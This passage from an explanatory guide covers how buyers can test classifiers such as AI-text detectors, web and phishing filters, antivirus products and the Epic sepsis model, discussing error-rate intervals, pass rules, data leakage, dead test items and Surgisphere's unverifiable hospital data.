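For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. Confirming a rate that low would take a test of about 3,000 unarmed visitors with no false alarms. A smaller test may leave the precision almost completely unknown. After 495 unarmed visitors and no false alarms, the false-positive rate could be zero or 0.6 percent. If it is zero, every alarm is correct. If it is 0.6 percent, only about one in seven is.

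The share of positives can also change after a test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. At that share, about 94 percent of the flags from a text detector with the scanner's error rates would be correct, but only a third would be correct if 1 percent of pages contained AI text.

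The same problem affects anyone who uses a detector to estimate how common AI text is. If the detector flags 3 percent of a school's essays, it does not follow that AI wrote 3 percent of them. The school can correct for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the same error rates, a 3 percent flag rate gives a corrected estimate of (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or about 1 percent, so most of the flags are false. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction that also includes the uncertainty about each detector's error rates in the final estimate. For the years before language models became common, the share of text flagged by one detector was substantially higher than the corrected estimate of AI text.

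### Thresholds and subgroups chosen afterwards

A confidence interval is too optimistic if the tester picked the best result before calculating it. Suppose a worthless detector gives random scores to 50 AI-written and 50 human essays. It will be right 50 percent of the time on average if the threshold is fixed in advance. If the tester instead picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on those essays, the average rises to about 56 percent. With 1,000 essays it would be about 52 percent, so a larger test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

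A vendor can also guarantee a false-positive rate of zero, even with the random detector, by setting the threshold just above the highest-scoring human essay in the test. A school can avoid these problems by using half its essays to choose the threshold and the other half to test the detector. Only the second half counts towards the 299, so the school needs about 600 human essays in all.

Error rates are less certain for subgroups because they contain fewer test items. If 33 of the school's 300 human essays are by pupils writing in a second language, and the detector flags none of them, its false-positive rate for such pupils could still be as high as 8.7 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the school would need 299 essays from that group, with none flagged.

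Performance can differ greatly between groups. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector Binoculars caught only 15 percent of the AI text in languages other than English. Another detector had fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university websites but more on .com sites, so a tester could make either detector look better by changing the mix of pages.

Results for small groups need their own intervals. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Google's Gemini imitated a scientist, or 48 percent, with a Wilson interval of 33 to 65 percent. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 fiction passages and one of 165 scientific ones. If the passages are independent, the intervals are 6 to 15 percent and 0.1 to 3.4 percent, so Originality.ai almost certainly does worse on fiction. But the 165 passages in each group come from only 33 authors. If each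 author counts once, the intervals widen to about 3 to 24 percent and 0 to 11 percent. These overlap, so the difference is much less certain.

A tester who checks enough groups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose a product treats 20 groups equally well, and the tester checks each group separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false warning each time. The chance of at least one false warning is 64 percent. The school should name the groups it cares about before the test. If it notices a problem in some other group, it can collect more essays from that group and test again.

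### Setting the pass rule before the test

The school also needs a rule for making a decision based on the number of errors. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define precisely what they will measure before they start. It also suggests a power analysis, which here means calculating how often a good product would pass a test of a given size.

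A serious drawback of the 299-essay test is that it would fail most detectors with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, even though that rate is "below 1 percent". Such a detector has only a 22 percent chance of classifying all 299 human essays correctly. The table compares four rules. Under each, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

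| Human essays | False positives allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | Almost 100% |

A school that can test only 299 essays will therefore reject many good detectors. It may prefer a weaker claim, such as a rate below 2 percent, which it could confirm with 149 essays and no errors.

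The rule must also specify whether the vendor has to show that the claim is true or the buyer has to show that it is false. Suppose a detector flags 6 of 500 human essays, or 1.2 percent. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6 percent, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the vendor's claim of a rate below 1 percent. A school deciding whether to buy can reasonably require the whole interval to fall below 1 percent. If it wants to cancel a contract because the vendor broke a promise, it should expect to need an interval entirely above 1 percent. The contract should specify which standard applies.

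The school can stop the test early once the detector has made too many errors to pass. It shouldn't add essays if the detector narrowly fails, unless the rule already allows for that. Suppose the school starts with 299 essays, finds one false positive and then extends the test to 473. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1 percent gets a second chance, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent.

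*FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023) sets a pass rule for the fingerprint and face readers that people use to log in without a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies the readers, and accredited laboratories test them. At the basic level, a laboratory tests a reader on 25 subjects. The reader may accept the wrong person in at most 1 percent of attempts and reject the right one in at most 7 percent. A higher level requires 245 subjects and lowers these limits to 0.01 percent and 5 percent.

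A laboratory that compares each subject with every other can get up to 300 pairs from only 25 subjects, just over the 299 needed to confirm a 1 percent error rate if no errors occur. With 245 subjects it can get up to 29,890 pairs, just short of the 29,956 needed for 0.01 percent. The pairs are not independent, however, because each subject appears in many of them. The rules also let up to four fingers from one person count as different subjects, so 25 subjects could be as few as seven people.

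## Finding leakage: answers that reach the classifier from elsewhere

A larger test makes a score more precise, but the score is still misleading if the classifier got answers from information it won't have in real use. The tester can't tell from the results which correct answers came from this leakage, so they have to think of likely sources and either remove them or compare scores with and without them.

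The best evidence about leakage comes from academic research, where outsiders can sometimes inspect the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had found leakage in 294 studies across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. We can't infer from these totals what share of all studies have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reports of errors.

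Kapoor and Narayanan also did their own check of research on predicting civil wars, using 12 papers that had published complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors that leaked information in all four, and in none of the other eight. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage of the complex models almost disappeared. In one paper, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, and a vendor's summary usually contains less detail than a journal article. A buyer should be especially suspicious of a product that does far better than all its competitors.

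Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart, and one from giving the model inputs it shouldn't have. The other three come from a test set that doesn't match the claim, because it ignores the order of events, contains the same people as the training data, or is a biased sample. A biased sample can inflate a score without any answers reaching the classifier, as when a test of autism detection leaves out borderline cases. Sampling bias therefore falls under the fourth condition in the first section.

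### Copies and relatives of training items

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added exact copies of 20 percent of the test items, with their answers, to the training data of eight classification tasks. The AUC rose by 1.5 percentage points on average. Random forests, which can memorise individual items, gained 2.6 points, while logistic regression gained 0.7. Several tasks were so easy that the scores could rise almost no further. On a harder artificial one, the copies added 4.8 points.

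Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets, with the types of model that memorise more easily gaining more from copies. He also found that using the test items when putting measurements on a common scale, an error that textbooks stress, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Reporting the best of ten runs with different random starting points added 0.045. Both studies used tables of numbers and fairly simple models, so their figures may not apply to large neural networks that read text or images.

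Different items from the same person can cause even more leakage than copies. Researchers who try to detect schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity often cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long. If they shuffle all the pieces before splitting them into training and test sets, the model trains on some pieces from a person and is tested on others. It can learn to recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis given in training.

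Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers on the subject. The median accuracy was 97 percent for analyses with leakage and 86 percent for those without. Because those analyses differed in other ways, Racz and Csukly also ran the same methods on three public datasets with both ways of dividing the data. The table gives their results for a model built from decision trees.

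| Dataset | People | Accuracy, pieces shuffled | Accuracy, each person kept on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| RepOD | 28 | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 94.4% | 64.9% |

Half the people in the RepOD dataset had schizophrenia, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. If each of the 28 people counts once, the Wilson interval around 64.7 percent runs from about 46 to 79 percent, which includes 50 percent, so a model that appeared nearly perfect may have learned nothing about the illness.

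The same mistake is common in research on Alzheimer's disease. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues got 94 percent accuracy on one set of brain scans when they divided the data by image slice and 66 percent when they divided it by person. Only two of the 44 studies in the review met all three of its requirements for a credible result.

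Whether a shared source counts as leakage depends on the claim. Suppose a vendor trains an essay detector on earlier work by a school's pupils, then tests it on other essays by the same pupils. If the detector recognises their styles, it will also do so when they submit new essays, so the test gives that school a fair estimate. Another school could not rely on the result, because the detector has not been trained on its pupils' work.

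### Inputs that already contain the answer

Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model for predicting high blood pressure that used the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input. A patient who takes these drugs has usually been diagnosed already. The model could score well by using the drug data but would be of little use for a new patient.

Sometimes an input is legitimate but isn't available until after the outcome is decided. A program meant to forecast a court's ruling might read a summary of the facts that the judges wrote after reaching their decision, and they may have emphasised the facts that supported it. Princeton's list includes a review of 171 papers on machine learning in law, 156 of which had problems such as information from after the outcome, illegitimate inputs or related cases in both training and test data.

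A tester can catch both errors by checking whether each input would exist, with the same content, when the customer needs the verdict. This usually takes someone who knows the customer's work. For example, a nurse knows that doctors order a certain blood test when they already suspect a particular disease, but a programmer may not.

### Lookup lists that match the tester's source

A tester of a commercial product also has to consider where the vendor gets its lists. Suppose a tester takes the addresses of 500 pornographic sites and 500 harmless ones from a public directory, and the vendor has loaded most of the same directory into its product. This overlap can happen without the vendor knowing about the test, because both went to the most convenient source.

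Suppose 96 percent of the test items are on the vendor's list with the right answers, and the product guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is:

0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98

The product scores 98 percent on the test even though it cannot classify anything new. If only 10 percent of a customer's items are on the list, it would be right 55 percent of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5). If nine in ten of the unlisted test items are harmless, always answering "harmless" for those instead of guessing raises the test score to 99.6 percent.

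The tester can expose this by scoring the unlisted items separately. In a test of 1,000 items only 40 are unlisted, but a product that guesses will get about 20 of those right, while one that can classify 98 percent of new items correctly will get about 39. Vendors seldom publish their lists, however, so it is hard to know which 40 items to score.

A lookup list is a fast and reliable way to catch malicious files or websites that many customers meet again and again. But it causes leakage if listed items make up a larger share of the test than of what the customer will meet, or if the vendor claims the product can recognise items nobody has seen before.

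### Labels taken from products that copy each other

In antivirus software, the labels in a test can come from the same place as a product's verdicts. VirusTotal is an online service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus products and shows their verdicts. Around the start of 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, made its own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other vendors were also flagging files from that group, according to ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010).

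ESET, a Kaspersky competitor that was not one of the 14, called the experiment "a little suspect" and pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. But the files were harmless, and the simplest explanation for the new flags is that other vendors relied on Kaspersky's.

Kaspersky blamed the way people test antivirus products. It explained on its research site, Securelist, that testers may have hundreds of thousands of files and can examine only some of them. They label the rest by the source's reputation and by how several scanners classify each file. A vendor that correctly passes a clean file will then lose points if its competitors flag it, so it has a reason to copy them.

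The practice has continued. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) lists the arguments vendors make when the laboratory records a false alarm against them. One is that the file must be malicious because other vendors detect it on a multi-scanner service. The laboratory calls this "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe".

Products can also agree because they are related. *ClarAVy* (2025), which describes software for combining antivirus verdicts, notes that some vendors license their scanning engine to others and that some companies own several products. The software therefore counts related products that give the same answer as one vote. If three of five products use the same engine, the majority vote is always that engine's verdict, and any other product that licensed the engine would get a perfect score when tested against that vote.

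Grouping products known to be related doesn't deal with copying between unrelated companies. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes rescanning 14,000 malicious files every day for more than a year and identifies five groups of products that tended to change their verdicts at similar times. This agreement has limits, since another study of about 80 products found no overall consensus. But a tester can't tell from a verdict alone whether the vendor analysed the file or looked up what others had decided. Testing with harmless programs that the tester has written avoids this problem.

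### Searching for copies

The most direct check for leakage is to compare the test items with the training data, or with public collections the vendor probably used.

1. Compare the files' hashes. This finds exact copies quickly, but changing a single character or pixel is enough to hide one.
2. Search for near-copies. For text, remove capital letters and punctuation, list every run of eight consecutive words, and count the runs that two texts share. For images, shrink each picture to a small grey grid, turn the grid into a short code, and count the differences between codes.
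3. Look at the closest pairs, and set the cut-off for a copy where the matches stop being real.
4. Look for other links, such as the same author, patient or camera.
5. Remove the linked items, or report their results separately.

Step 2 tolerates small edits. A 500-word essay contains 493 runs of eight words. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them, so about 97 percent of the distinct runs across the two versions appear in both. A translation or a thorough rewrite could share no runs with the original.

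An incomplete search for leakage can be falsely reassuring. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain-tumour scans, at first estimated that leakage had added less than half a percentage point to its models' accuracy. That estimate missed some of the copies and compared leaked images with clean ones from different sources. The researchers then retrained the same models on the same images, this time keeping copies and scans of the same patient together when splitting the data. Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. With one group of models it fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points even for images that shared only a patient with the training data, so a search for copies alone would have missed much of the problem. Accuracy hardly changed on average for the 750 images that had neither a copy nor a patient in common with the training data, which is good evidence that these links had inflated the original results.

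If the training data are secret, the buyer can search for copies only on the web and in the public collections it can think of. Finding none doesn't rule out a private copy. The vendor could run the search itself after the test, or give an independent auditor hashes of its training items, though hashes would reveal only exact copies. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote 21 questions that developers can answer to argue that their results are free of leakage. A buyer could send these questions to a vendor, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

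### Comparing old items with new ones

A tester can keep training items out of a test by using only items newer than the model, as the school did with its essays. To find out whether training items have inflated a score, the tester can also include older items, record when each item first became public, and compare the score on items from before the model's completion date with the score on items from after it.

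Suppose a detector gets 97 percent of 500 older texts right and 85 percent of 500 newer ones. Leakage could explain the 12-point drop, but the newer texts might also be harder, for example because they come from better chatbots. To check, the tester can run the same texts through a second detector that was finished before any of them became public. If the second detector's accuracy falls from 90 to 87 percent, the newer texts are probably about 3 points harder, and something else, possibly leakage, explains the other 9 points. If its accuracy also falls by 12 points, there is no sign of leakage. This comparison is rough because a text that is hard for one detector may be easy for another.

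This check doesn't require access to the training data, but it depends on the vendor giving the true date on which it completed the model. It can also miss leakage when a new item repeats old material, such as a recent web page that reprints an old article, or when the vendor obtained an item privately before it was published. If the product also uses a lookup list, the vendor may update that list every hour after completing the model, so the new items have to be ones that nobody has put online before the test.

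### Crossing content with address

A web filter can classify a picture correctly by analyzing the picture or by recognizing its address. To find out which it does, the tester needs pages with pornographic pictures and pages without them, at both known and unknown addresses. In this example, a known address is one that appears on public lists of pornographic sites, and the tester tries 50 pages of each of the four kinds. The table shows how many pages three imaginary products would block.

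| Product | Known address, pornographic | Known address, harmless | New address, pornographic | New address, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines content only | 45 | 2 | 45 | 2 |
| Uses a lookup list only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the list, then examines content | 50 | 50 | 45 | 2 |

On a test that used only pornographic pages from known addresses and harmless pages from new ones, the lookup list would score 100 out of 100, and the product that examines content would score 93. Pages at new addresses show whether a product can classify content, which is why Wired News gave BAIR pictures with random filenames. Harmless pages at known addresses show how much the list overrides the content.

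If the filter runs on the buyer's own network, a technician can put harmless content at a known address by redirecting requests for that address to a test server. This won't work with an online service that fetches the page itself. The tester could then use harmless pages that already exist on listed sites, such as a privacy policy, or buy a listed address that its owner has given up. Kaspersky's experiment did the equivalent for antivirus software by putting harmless files on a list of malicious ones.

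The pictures at new addresses must be new too, because the vendor may also keep a list of known pictures or have trained on them. If the training data is secret, the tester can be sure the pictures are new only by making them. Each new address works for only one test, since the vendor can add it to its list of addresses afterwards. The tester also can't tell from the results whether a person at the company looked at the page.

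### Removing the part that should decide the answer

If a classifier still does well after the tester has deleted the relevant content, it must be getting answers from something else. A school with 600 test essays, half of them AI-written, could replace the text of every essay with the same neutral paragraph while keeping the filenames, file properties and order. A detector that reads only the text would then give every file the same verdict and get exactly 300 right. If it gets 360 right, the files contain some other clue, because random answers would score that high less than once in a hundred thousand tests.

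The test works best as a check on the tester's own preparation. It won't reveal that a detector has memorised the essays, because deleting an essay also deletes what the detector would have recognised. It also won't reveal clues in the writing itself, such as AI passages that all stop mid-sentence. The product might respond to the strange input with an error or a default verdict, which the tester should count separately.

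The tester can instead remove a suspicious input and keep the rest. A large drop in the score shows that the classifier relied on that input, but the tester still has to decide whether the input would be available in time for a real prediction. A vendor that keeps its model secret may not let customers remove inputs. If the product makes repeated predictions, a customer can still compare those made before and after the suspicious information arrived.

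### The Epic Sepsis Model

Researchers at the University of Michigan applied this approach to a sepsis prediction model in hundreds of hospitals. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, sells the model, which uses those records to give each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The original version used antibiotic orders as an input. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

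*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. These counts give a sensitivity of 33 percent, a false-positive rate of 17 percent and a precision of 12 percent.

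Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the moment they recognised it. Singh's team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

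Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63.

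Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The study did find 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. Finding them would have meant responding to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each such patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check an alert, but this ratio is a more useful way to judge the product than the AUC.

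A larger study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested for leakage more directly. It used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier in steps. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians had begun to act: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

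| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that counted warnings until the patient met the criteria would therefore have credited the model with many warnings that came after a clinician already suspected something. Without those warnings, the precision was about the same as the share of stays with sepsis, so the alerts were no better than random alerts.

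It is less certain that the model had been copying the clinicians, because it also had less data early in a stay. Patients' records contained a median of 22 orders when treatment began, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used information such as vital signs and age, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On that comparison, more than half of Epic's drop might have happened even if its model had not relied on orders.

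The scoring method may also have contributed. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arriving, while half of the other patients stayed for at least 86 hours. Patients who never had sepsis could therefore have had many more scores, and one unusually high score was enough to count against the model. This could help explain an AUC slightly below 0.5.

Epic responded to this study by citing evidence from other hospitals. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson said published studies of the same model had found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, compared emergency patients whose clinicians could see the warnings with others who had usual care, and reported that the first group got antibiotics sooner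 and had more days alive and out of hospital.

Those results are compatible with Michigan's. A warning that appears after a doctor has ordered a blood test may still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to hurry. Leakage undermines the claim that the model detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, but a hospital could have good reasons to use the model anyway. Other hospitals' results on how well the model ranks patients by risk are closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies, with cohorts totaling 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65.

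Epic had meanwhile replaced the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to act, so the new version appears to give useful early warnings.

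The results also show some other problems a buyer has to look for. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 13 to 26 percent. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely have copied the other's threshold. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent.

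The labels still depend partly on what clinicians did. Under the study's definition, a patient could count as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed would count as healthy, and an alert for that patient would count as a false positive. An alert could also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics in a doubtful case, which could then be labeled sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that its alerts did not add many sepsis labels. However, all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

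Epic says that 95 organizations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still had the original. A hospital that reads a favourable study therefore has to check which version it has installed.

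## Test items that are unreachable, missing or invented

The Michigan researchers could recheck the hospital records they used. Testers of web filters and image classifiers often start from a list of addresses, some of which no longer work by the day of the test. The product may classify those addresses anyway, and a careless tester will score the results. A vendor's own test set has a worse problem if nobody outside the company can trace its items to a real page, picture or patient.

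### How an unexamined item gets a score

Suppose a tester sends a phishing filter the address of a page that imitates a bank's website to steal passwords. The filter has to find the server, download the page and convert it into a form the model can process. This fails if the domain has expired, the server responds too slowly, the download stops halfway or the file is unreadable. The model then has nothing to classify, but the filter still has to send the customer's browser an answer. If it can only block or allow, it returns a default verdict, the answer it gives when it has not examined the input. Exotrope's failed image server may have produced both of BAIR's contradictory results in this way.

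If the default is "block", every dead phishing page counts as a success and every dead harmless page as a false positive. If it is "allow", the dead phishing pages count as misses and the harmless ones as successes. The verdict alone doesn't show whether it came from the model or the default.

Sometimes a page does load, but it is the wrong one. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) lists the common cases: the host has put up a takedown notice, the site redirects to something harmless, or the attacker shows innocent content to visitors who look like automated scanners. If a filter correctly classifies a takedown notice as harmless, the tester will still record a miss because the item is labelled "phishing".

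The tester's own scripts can also go wrong. Haselton worried that his scripts might have recorded a site as blocked when it was actually down.

To find out a classifier's default answer, a tester can include some items that nobody could classify, such as web addresses at an unregistered domain or an image file cut off halfway. If a phishing filter labels 20 addresses that have never existed as "phishing", the tester needs to check its other "phishing" results against a record of which pages loaded. A better-designed filter would return "could not scan" for those addresses.

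### Dead links in published test sets

Dalton and colleagues checked two earlier collections of saved web pages, one by Aljofey and colleagues and one called Crawling2024. They removed duplicates, pages with no content, and pages with titles like "404 Not Found", then spent about an hour per collection inspecting groups of similar pages by hand. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Collection | Label | Number of pages | Empty or error page | Rejected for any reason |
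|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aljofey and colleagues | Phishing | 27,280 | 53% | 66% |
| | Harmless | 32,972 | 19% | 36% |
| Crawling2024 | Phishing | 26,687 | 29% | 44% |
| | Harmless | 29,428 | 3% | 15% |

Dalton and colleagues estimate that a complete inspection would leave only about 3,200 of the 27,280 phishing pages in the first collection. They were introducing a rival collection, and a filter based on titles could reject a few working phishing pages, but there are too many error pages for that to explain much of the result.

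In Crawling2024, about 90 percent of the pages with error titles are labeled "phishing". A classifier trained on part of that collection could learn that "404 Not Found" means phishing, and would then do well on the error pages in the rest. A filter that wasn't trained on any of the collection would more likely classify those pages as harmless, which would lower its score.

Image collections have a similar problem because their makers often publish links instead of pictures, partly for copyright reasons. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 intact pictures from one such collection, Incidents1M. The download program checked that each file was complete, since partial downloads and error pages can be saved as images. When a link failed permanently, the program replaced it with another from the remaining 1.7 million.

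Replacing unreachable items keeps a test at its planned size, but the result still describes only the kinds of pictures that can still be downloaded. The missing pictures may differ only slightly from the available ones. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images that failed to download from a large web collection with 1,000 that succeeded. The missing ones were slightly larger on average and had slightly more faces.

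Older lists of links lose more items. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible. Some failures are temporary, however. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* followed 4,387 links from an online journal for 25 weeks. At the first check, 27.8 percent failed, but many links went down and later came back. A tester should therefore try a link several times before calling it dead. With phishing pages, though, waiting a few days may lose more items than it recovers.

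### Five hundred phishing addresses, 200 of them dead

Suppose 200 of a tester's 500 phishing addresses are dead, and the filter catches 210 of the 300 live ones. The filter's measured sensitivity depends on how the tester treats the 200 dead ones.

| Treatment of the dead pages | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as caught | 410 / 500 | 82% |
| Leave them out | 210 / 300 | 70% |
| Count them as missed | 210 / 500 | 42% |

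The 70 percent figure is the right one for a claim that the filter recognises live phishing pages, provided the dead pages would have been about as hard to recognise as the live ones. Dalton and colleagues note that phishing pages on hijacked legitimate sites are especially likely to disappear, because the owner or the hosting company removes them. If the filter is worse at spotting such pages, 70 percent is too high. The report should state the 200 exclusions next to the score.

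The 82 percent figure instead measures how often someone who clicked on one of these addresses would have avoided a phishing page, counting dead pages as safe because they can't steal a password. With no filter at all, the same person would have been safe 40 percent of the time, so a report should never give the 82 percent figure without the 40 percent one.

The tester should count the pages as missed if the product was at fault. If the tester's own browser opened all 200 pages when the filter timed out and let them through, a customer would have reached them too, so the filter's sensitivity was 42 percent. If the browser opened only 50 of the 200, the tester should count those 50 as missed and leave out the other 150, which gives a sensitivity of 210 out of 350, or 60 percent.

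A filter that blocks whatever it fails to load would have protected customers from those 50 pages. It would also block harmless pages on slow servers, so those blocks belong in the false-positive rate. A test can easily understate that rate, because harmless test pages go offline less often than phishing pages. On Crawling2024, a program that blocked every empty or error page and allowed everything else would have a sensitivity of 29 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent without recognising any phishing pages.

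If the tester doesn't know why the 200 pages failed or how hard they were to classify, they can only report a range from 42 to 82 percent. A larger test with the same share of dead pages, such as 2,000 out of 5,000, wouldn't narrow that range. The Wilson interval around 210 out of 300 runs only from 65 to 75 percent because it leaves out the dead pages.

A wide range can still be enough to settle some claims. A vendor that promised 90 percent has failed even if the filter would have caught every dead page, but a promise of 75 percent can't be judged without knowing how many of those pages it would have caught.

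The width of the range equals the share of items that are missing, so a tester who wants it no wider than 5 percentage points can lose at most 25 of 500 items. Dalton and colleagues limited their losses by visiting each web address within minutes of a report, with a full browser and from varied network addresses. The tester can also save the pages and serve the copies from a closed network. The filter then cannot use any information it could properly have taken from the original address, so the result measures only how well it judges content.

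### Surgisphere's hospitals

Some test items may never have existed, unlike a web page that has since gone offline. In 2020, a company called Surgisphere supplied data on hospital patients whose existence nobody outside the company could confirm.

The data became famous through a study that the Lancet published on May 22 of that year. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization and others suspended trials of the drug. Offord reports in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere* that the study's stated sample was 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and that only Surgisphere had access to the database. The company's founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

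Surgisphere had also helped to make a classifier, the COVID-19 Severity Scoring Tool, with the African Federation for Emergency Medicine (AFEM). It sorted patients by whether they were likely to need a ventilator, oxygen or neither. According to the *COVID-19 Severity Scoring Tool User Guide*, the tool was derived by machine learning from data on 13,500 patients in multiple countries, and an early assessment suggested that it "correctly classifies 93.6% of patients". The guide doesn't state how many patients were in that assessment or where they came from.

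Within days of the Lancet study, researchers from around the world signed an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). They pointed out that the study's five Australian hospitals had reported more deaths than the whole country. Surgisphere replied that it had put one Asian hospital in the wrong group. The signatories also doubted that Surgisphere's African hospitals, which supposedly all had sophisticated electronic monitoring, could have treated nearly a quarter of the continent's known cases and recorded 40 percent of its deaths.

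The Guardian then telephoned seven hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney, and all of them denied any role and said they had never heard of Surgisphere. In StatsChat's *Chloroquine, yet again* (2020), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that Australia was a good place to check because it had so few cases that the numbers were possible only if a handful of large hospitals had taken part.

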